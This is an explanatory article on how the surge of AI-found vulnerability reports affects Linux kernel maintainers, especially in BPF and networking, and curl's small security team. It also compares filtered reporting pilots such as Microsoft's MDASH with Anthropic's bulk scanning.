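BPF programs run inside the kernel. A company might use one to count network packets or drop those from an attacker. This is faster than copying the data out to an ordinary program, but a mistake inside the kernel can crash the whole machine or expose its memory.

Before a BPF program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyzes what the program could do. For example, it rejects a program that reads the 40th byte of each packet without first checking the packet's length, because some packets are shorter than that. Another component, the just-in-time compiler, then usually translates the approved program into instructions for the processor.

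The verifier must track every value a program might produce, including after loops and calls to other functions. If it wrongly calculates that a packet has at least 40 bytes, it will approve a program that reads past the end of the packet. Mistakes like this can be serious security holes, and they can often be found by reading the code closely, which LLMs can do without a break.

BPF is still gaining features, which will bring new bugs. According to Tux Machines' *LWN on Linux Kernel, BPF, and Power Management and Scheduling* (2026), developers have added arenas, which are areas of memory where programs can build their own data structures without the verifier checking every access, and are working on programs that can pause and resume.

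### The announcement of 8 November

Torvalds released the second test version of Linux 7.4 on 8 November. He said networking and BPF made up about a third of it, excluding thousands of simple changes made by a script. He also wrote that AI fixes had driven much of the release, and that he would stop repeating this because people could take it for granted.

Torvalds then said that Alexei Starovoitov, who helped create the modern version of BPF and is one of its lead maintainers, had told him that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, at least in BPF. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. He saw it as a sign that the situation might be starting to improve, but told people not to expect a quick change.

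Tom's Hardware reported that BPF had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. The announcement mentions only "fixes", which could come from people, AI tools or both. Three days later, Lorenzo Stoakes cut back his memory management reviews because of AI-generated patches, so the relief in BPF hadn't extended to that part of the kernel.

The announcement gives no counts of fixes or reports, but its list of changes shows who was writing the fixes. Starovoitov had 40 changes in that week's release, more than anyone else. Twelve dealt only with tests, including three that repaired existing tests. The other 28 changed working code, mostly to close gaps in the verifier, arenas and BPF's handling of network packets.

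### What fixes and reports say about the backlog

Even if BPF developers are fixing bugs faster than new ones arrive, as Starovoitov claims, clearing the backlog could take months. Suppose they had 300 unfixed bugs and fixed 50 a week while people reported 40 new ones. The backlog would shrink by 10 a week and take 30 weeks to clear.

Fixes could outnumber new reports while the backlog grows, because developers who run AI tools on their own code often send a fix for a bug nobody has reported. With 40 reports and 50 fixes a week, if 30 of the fixes were of this kind, only 20 would deal with reported bugs, and a backlog of 300 would grow by 20 a week. Duplicate reports distort the comparison in the other direction. If the 40 reports described only 15 different bugs, those 20 fixes would be enough to shrink the backlog.

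Reports can also fall because people stop sending them. According to LinuxStans, readers on Reddit suggested this, and also suggested that maintainers may have become quicker at filtering out bad reports.

Starovoitov is better placed than anyone to judge, and he probably meant that his own backlog of reports was shrinking. To confirm this, someone would need to count the distinct BPF bugs still open at the end of each week. Public emails allow a partial count, because under the new rules fixes for AI-found bugs go to the mailing lists, but that count would miss the private reports.

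The size of each test version is a misleading measure of whether developers are fixing bugs faster than they arrive. A large release full of fixes may mean that many new bugs are arriving, or that developers are working through old ones.

### Why BPF might be ahead

Chris Mason was running his AI reviewer on BPF patches before Sashiko adopted his prompts in March. If the reviewer catches a bug before the merge, nobody has to report it later. But Mason's tool was also checking networking patches then, and networking is one of the most overloaded areas of the kernel. Early review also does little about bugs in code merged ten years ago, unless someone runs the tool on old code.

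Mason has since done the same with OverlayFS, which combines several file systems into one. He found more than a dozen bugs, some of which ordinary users could have triggered, according to Phoronix's *OverlayFS Sees Many Fixes Thanks To AI Code Review*. BPF may have gone through a burst like this earlier than other areas, in which case reports about OverlayFS should also drop off in the coming months.

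The tests sent with many of Starovoitov's fixes probably help a little. A reviewer can run a test before and after a fix to see whether it works, and the test will fail if someone brings the bug back. This speeds up fixing, but it doesn't stop people from finding other bugs. Most BPF tests also run on any ordinary computer, while someone who fixes a driver for a rare network card needs the card.

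An expert who writes the fixes himself can save several rounds of email with a reporter who doesn't understand the code. Starovoitov's 40 changes fit this explanation, but David Hildenbrand had 37 in the same release, mostly in memory management, where Stoakes was giving up reviews, so one very productive developer is evidently not enough to keep up. BPF may do better because the same few people understand nearly all of it.

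The last possibility is that AI tools have already found most of the bugs they are able to find in BPF. The duplicates that overwhelmed the security list could help to test this. If two people search the same code independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total:

total bugs ≈ (bugs found by A × bugs found by B) ÷ bugs found by both

The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many bugs remain in BPF. Suppose one search finds 100 bugs and another finds 80. If 60 are the same, the searches have found 120 different bugs out of an estimated 133, so about 13 are left. If only 10 are the same, they have found 170 out of an estimated 800, so about 630 are left. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It would give too low a number here, because tools built on similar models tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the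 same hard ones.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Early AI review | Few reports about BPF code merged since the review began |
| Tests sent with fixes | Fixes merged sooner, and fewer of them needing a second fix |
| A small expert team | Fixes slowing sharply when one or two people are away |
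| Fewer bugs left to find | New searches mostly finding bugs that are already known |

Most of this is fairly easy to check, because fixes usually have a tag naming the change that introduced the bug. On the current evidence, the expert team and the ease of testing seem to me the most likely reasons, since networking had early AI review and still fell behind. The idea that fewer bugs were left seems the weakest, at least as a lasting explanation, because five of Starovoitov's 28 code changes were to arenas, a fairly new feature.

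### Networking, where the fixes kept piling up

Networking shares many developers and a mailing list tradition with BPF, but it includes drivers for a vast range of hardware. In October its maintainers, who had already called themselves completely overwhelmed, moved more than 50 fixes from Linux 7.3 to 7.4. They also asked the maintainers of smaller parts of networking to send less. The remaining batch was still large, and Kicinski told Torvalds that the "situation is what it is", according to Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel*.

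Moving a fix to the next version gives people more time to test it but doesn't reduce the review it needs. Work can also pile up when developers are away briefly. According to Torvalds, quoted in *Linux 7.2-rc5* (Schestowitz, 2026), some networking work waited a week in July while developers were at a conference, and networking then made up over a third of the fifth test version of Linux 7.2.

Networking gained another maintainer in late November, which should help, though perhaps less than expected. The number of changes across the whole kernel during the merge window rose by 21% from Linux 7.3 to 7.4. If networking's load rose at the same rate, a team of five would need a sixth person just to keep up, and more help to clear the existing backlog.

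### Kroah-Hartman's 18 months

Kroah-Hartman expects the heavy load to last about 18 months. It would end around September 2027 if counted from March 2026, when he noticed that AI reports had become useful, or in spring 2028 if counted from autumn 2026. In September, he advised developers not to panic, to run AI models on their own machines, and to fix the bugs.

The argument for such a limit is that the kernel contains a finite number of old bugs. A new bug-finding tool finds many easy bugs at first and then fewer, as earlier automated tools did. Once developers have fixed the old bugs and check new patches with the same tools before merging them, the number of reports should settle at a lower level.

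But better models keep coming out, and each may find bugs that the last one missed. In mid-October, OpenAI scanned the kernel and reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities, roughly as many as the CVEs for all of Linux 7.2. It built working attacks that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer through 948 different bugs, and it prepared a possible patch for each bug. Ten days later, developers had merged or queued fixes for 104 of the vulnerabilities and were publicly discussing another 299. OpenAI is reporting the vulnerabilities in stages, and even if those figures refer only to the 948 bugs, more than 500 were still to come.

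New code will also keep bringing new bugs. The kernel grew by about 586,000 lines between 7.3 and the first test version of 7.4, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, though many of those lines only list hardware settings for AMD graphics cards. Eighteen months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for working through the bugs that today's tools can find, but an optimistic one for reports to return to their old level.

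So far there is little sign of a drop across the kernel. On 1 November Torvalds hoped that the record merge window meant fewer AI fixes in the weeks of testing. Three weeks later he called the fourth test version huge, with many small fixes everywhere (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4*). The fifth, on 29 November, was also large and again included fixes by LLMs for error handling (sk, 2026, *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released*). Linux 7.4 should come out around 20 December, and the merge window that follows will be a better guide because few developers will be rushing to get work into a long-term version.

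## Security reports to curl, and a filtered alternative from Microsoft and GitHub

More than 3,000 developers contributed to Linux 7.3, so the kernel project can spread its bug reports among many people. The data transfer tool curl has a security team of seven. In 2025 the team wasted much of its time on flaws that AI tools had made up. By April 2026 the reports were much better, but so many arrived that the team accepted none in July.

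In November, Microsoft and GitHub described an alternative in which specialists checked an AI tool's findings from six open source projects, and the maintainers received only about one in a hundred.

### What curl is and who looks after it

People can use the curl command to download files, and other programs can transfer data through its library, libcurl, which is in phones, cars, televisions and fridges. Stenberg, who has led the project for almost thirty years, estimates that there are 30 billion installations, though this is rough because most companies that use libcurl never tell him.

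No company or foundation owns curl. Stenberg works on it full time, and some of the maintainers sell support for it. Stenberg (2026) lists seven people on the security team, including himself.

For each report, the team has to decide whether the problem is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or something the documentation already warns about. For a vulnerability, the team also rates the severity, writes a fix and a test, works out which versions have the flaw, and publishes an advisory with a CVE number. If the flaw is invented, the work ends once somebody shows that the flaw doesn't exist.

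### Invented flaws and the end of payments

curl used to pay people who found real vulnerabilities. Reports came through HackerOne, a site that handles them for companies and open source projects. The program had brought in almost 600 reports in a little over six years, and the rate had reached three or four a week, according to Stenberg.

By December 2025 it was higher, and few of the reports were any good. In his weekly email to the curl mailing list, Stenberg (2025) counted six HackerOne reports by 13 December, two of them obvious slop and one of them real. Twelve more arrived the next week, and the team confirmed none. Stenberg (2025) felt as if he had done nothing but handle reports all week. Nine more arrived by 27 December, and the team confirmed one. Stenberg (2025) complained that some took a long time to disprove. One ran to 736 lines. Over the three weeks, the team confirmed 2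 of the 27 reports, or 7%.

But AI tools had also found all three vulnerabilities that curl was waiting to announce in mid-December 2025. The people who used those tools had presumably checked the results before sending them. Curl was also receiving good reports by email, which the HackerOne count leaves out.

Rewards make it worthwhile to submit reports without checking them. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for each real vulnerability. Someone whose reports are right one time in fifty earns an average of $20 a report, which is good pay if an AI tool writes each one in two minutes.

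Stenberg ended the payments on 1 February 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 12 February that reports had become less frequent, though some slop still arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move to GitHub a mistake and returned to HackerOne from 1 March, still without paying for reports. That month HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a long-running reward program for open source. Node.js, which relied on the program for funding, then paused its own rewards, according to Help Net Security's *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (2026).

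### Better reports, and many more of them

In the week to 11 April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg (2026) wrote that quality remained high even though AI had helped with most of them, and that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. A week later, Stenberg (2026) called the influx a "high volume high quality flood". The share of reports confirmed had recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of his posts.

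By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). On 5 June, Stenberg had thirteen vulnerabilities to announce with the next release, already a record (Stenberg, 2026), and a week later he had eighteen (Stenberg, 2026). In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

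The reports probably improved more because of better AI models than because of anything curl did. Stenberg polled other maintainers, and dozens of major projects, including Firefox, git and Django, had seen the same trend. Ending payments may also have helped.

The reports in 2026 were better than the 15% confirmed share suggests. Another 43% or so described ordinary bugs, so well over half pointed to something worth fixing. Many of the rest probably described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, which Stenberg says is a common problem. The reports had become reliable about what the code does, but were still unreliable about whether that behaviour was a security problem.

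Accurate reports also take longer to deal with. Suppose it takes one hour to dismiss a report, three to fix an ordinary bug and ten to handle a vulnerability. Ten worthless reports then take 10 hours. Ten reports in the 2026 proportions take

(1.5 × 10) + (4.3 × 3) + (4.2 × 1) ≈ 32 hours.

If twice as many reports arrive, that becomes 64 hours. The real increase was smaller because some of the 2025 reports were good, but curl's team still had more work after the slop had gone.

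### The pause in July

In June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the curl team would not handle vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. People could still report ordinary bugs and send pull requests, and customers with support contracts would get full service. The team also delayed the next release by two weeks to allow time for any backlog.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt better within days. They reviewed waiting pull requests, returned to code they had neglected and took time off. One person emailed Stenberg a vulnerability report anyway, and he ignored it. Several other projects took a break too.

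Stenberg had thought that worried companies might buy support contracts to stay covered during the pause, but none did. He concluded that curl's commercial users weren't worried, although some may not have heard about the pause or may not know that their products contain curl.

The pause could have delayed the response to a serious flaw. On 15 September the team received a report of one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading data to it. An attack would have been very hard to carry out, and the team rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical. They confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix 29 days later. If the same report had arrived on 1 July, nobody would have read it for 33 days.

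The rest didn't reduce the number of reports that followed. According to Stenberg, curl's early September release fixed nine vulnerabilities, and its 14 October release fixed 22.

### Minor flaws in public, and 45 reports at once

In the autumn Stenberg wrote that slop was still "practically gone", but that all of curl's key maintainers were overloaded. Hundreds of reports had arrived within a few months, all made with some help from AI. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws on curl's public issue page, and only reports of high and critical ones stay private.

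Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes that more people will share the work. Researchers already use AI to search each newly announced fix for mistakes, and if the fix is handled in public, they can do this before the release. However, attackers can also see the flaw some weeks before users get the fix. That seems acceptable for minor flaws, and over 90% of submissions in recent years have been rated below high severity.

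The new rule had its first big test on 5 November, when curl received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. A curl maintainer had signed the project up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open source code. Stenberg posted the 45 vulnerability claims publicly over several days to avoid overwhelming the team.

The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw it warned about. After the first 34, the team had counted six low-severity vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so it must have changed its mind about at least one, which suggests that these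 cases are hard to judge even for experts.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of December 2025 | 27 through HackerOne | 2 (7%) |
| Week to 11 April 2026 | 7 | 1 (14%) |
| Spring 2026 | More than 7 a week by May | About 15–16% |
| July 2026 | None accepted | |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 5 (11%) |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because the curl team had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, while in the spring Stenberg had expected nearly 50 for the whole year.

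OSS Scanner also found the serious flaw reported in September, but Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported that one herself and included a complete working demonstration that Stenberg called awesome. The scanner can find important flaws, and the maintainers had a much easier time when a person had picked one out and explained it.

### How 9,791 findings became 99 reports

Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, tried this kind of selection on a larger scale. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot on six open source projects with a Microsoft system called Codename MDASH. The projects included the image tool ImageMagick, the web framework Express and the web server Caddy. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* gives the totals and the order of the steps:

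1. AI agents searched the code and produced 9,791 potential problems.
2. Software removed duplicates.
3. Software sorted what was left.
4. Security specialists checked the remaining findings.
5. The maintainers received 99 private reports, each with a proposed fix.

ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Deploys Codename MDASH AI Scanning for Government* (2026) explains how the automated part works. MDASH has more than 100 agents, each looking for one kind of flaw. A second group then weighs the evidence for and against each finding, focusing mainly on whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and do real harm with it. The system merges duplicates, tries to trigger each flaw where it can, and ranks the results.

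As with Sashiko, an invented flaw can survive this filtering, because AI both finds the flaws and checks them. In the pilot, the specialists were there to catch any invented flaws that got through.

The maintainers received 99 of the 9,791 original findings, or about 1%. At 20 minutes per finding, reading the full list would have taken an average of 544 hours per project, or more than 13 working weeks. Reading the 99 reports would take an average of five and a half hours per project. Software filtering accounted for some of the time saved, and specialists did the rest of the reading.

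Many of the other 9,692 findings were duplicates, and some may have been real bugs too minor to report. A strict filter leaves out findings that a project might want to know about. Anthropic's scan of curl rated only one of the 45 flaws as medium and the others as low. If Anthropic had sent only the medium one, curl would have received a single report of a real vulnerability but missed four other vulnerabilities and 36 bugs. Curl's team was so tired that this might still have been better for them than receiving every report.

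By 15 November the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 problems. The proposed fixes probably helped, though maintainers still had to check them. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher whose study found that about half of AI-generated security patches fail. Several of the patches in curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read a long report and then write the fix.

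### Why Anthropic's fix rate looks so much lower

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its most capable models to find and fix vulnerabilities. By 2 November the project had found 37,966 potential flaws, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck excluded 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Of the rest, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had been received by maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 had yet to be reported by Anthropic.

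| | MDASH pilot | Anthropic's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Potential flaws found | 9,791 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 99 (1%) | 5,083 (13%) |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 55 (56%) | 217 (4%) |

Garrity calls the findings underwhelming and says the project is giving maintainers more work than they can handle. The complaint about workload is fair, but 56% and 4% measure different things.

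Many of the reports in the ledger are recent. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since Garrity's previous count in September, but only 15 more flaws had been fixed. In September, the ledger had 2,736 entries and 202 fixes, or about 7%, which is still low but higher than the current rate.

Specialists had checked all 99 reports from MDASH, while Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. It is unclear how many of those are in the ledger. The six projects in the pilot probably knew that reports were coming, while Anthropic was scanning more than 1,000 projects by May. Some of those may have had only one volunteer to deal with the results. A maintainer may also fix a flaw without anybody updating the ledger.

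By 22 May, before the bulk deliveries, maintainers had received 1,596 reports from Anthropic and merged 97 fixes, or 6%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the findings by then and judged 91% of them real, though Anthropic had probably not picked the 1,900 at random. So the low fix rate doesn't mean the reports were false. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

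Reports with a high fix rate can also create a lot of work. The curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in its November batch (73%) by the time Stenberg wrote about them later that month. That rate was higher than in the MDASH pilot, but Stenberg was thinking about leaving the program because most of the problems were so trivial.

### Who would pay for the checking

Even the companies that build the models have too few people to check the results. On 8 October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 potential vulnerabilities, had manually reviewed about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Partly for this reason, it launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan. They get the findings sooner but have to check the results themselves.

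GitHub is testing the automated part of MDASH with selected customers as Deep Scan, meant for security audits and major releases, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Deep Scan adds its findings to the project's own list of security alerts, and GitHub's tools can propose fixes. But a project apparently has to supply its own specialists. A small volunteer project would then get a shorter list of findings than a cruder tool would produce, but still a much longer one than the six pilot projects got.

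Having specialists check AI-generated findings is expensive. The security company Contrast Security scanned two million lines of code with AI tools for about $315, but sorting through the findings cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much. Contrast sells a competing approach to security, so it has a reason to emphasise this cost. It also found that a scanner run three times on identical code reproduced only 17% of its findings, which suggests that a project would have to pay for checking more than once.

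Microsoft's specialists may be especially hard to match. Several members of the team that built MDASH came from the winners of a $29.5 million government contest for systems that find and fix flaws automatically, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Microsoft and GitHub can justify the expense because a successful pilot helps sell the product and because they depend on open source software themselves.

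GitHub's Security Lab works in a similar way. Its researchers use AI agents to look for flaws, confirm every finding by hand, and send each report from their own accounts so that maintainers have someone to ask. They also help write and test the fix. Peter Stöckli of the lab said it tries to handle false positives itself, and that 95% of what it reports gets fixed (Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026)). The figure is the lab's own, but it makes sense that maintainers would finish more fixes when someone helps them.

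People who report flaws on their own have much less reason to be this careful. Checking a finding properly might take a day, and in that time someone else with the same tool may report it unchecked and get the credit. Several people often report the same AI-found bug to Linux on the same day, so the risk is real.

Stenberg advises reporters to begin with a short summary they wrote themselves, and to supply a reproducer and a proposed patch. An AI tool can now produce a good reproducer from a prompt or two, so asking for one hardly slows anyone down. The summary may be the better test. Stenberg thinks people who can't explain a flaw in a few sentences don't understand it well enough to report it. But reporters could have an AI tool write the summary too, and a busy maintainer might not notice.

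Outside money could pay for more specialists. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from funders including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to help projects handle the growing number of security reports. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, the grants would pay for about 62 specialists for a year. At Contrast's prices, they would cover the findings from one scan of each of about 98 large programs. This would greatly help the projects that received the money, but one research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 14,090 findings in 3,915 projects in two months, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026).

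The money would go furthest if people checked each finding once for everyone. The Palo Alto team is working with maintainers and two clearinghouses, Lightwell and Akrites, to get its findings fixed. A clearinghouse could combine five reports of the same flaw and send the project a single report with a tested fix. It would have to work quickly, because an attacker might find the flaw before the project received the report.

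Guides are a cheaper form of help. In November the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, published one on using AI to find and fix flaws. *Handling Your First GHSA*, from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, takes maintainers through their first private security report on GitHub, from triage to publishing the fix. Guides like these can help beginners avoid some mistakes, but curl's team already knows how to handle reports, having dealt with well over a thousand.

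Projects can also give reporters a reason to check their own work. curl could copy Linux's rule that first-time reporters start with a single report, and it would make sense to apply the rule to companies too. But most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, and if each has only one report to send, the limit won't shorten the queue.
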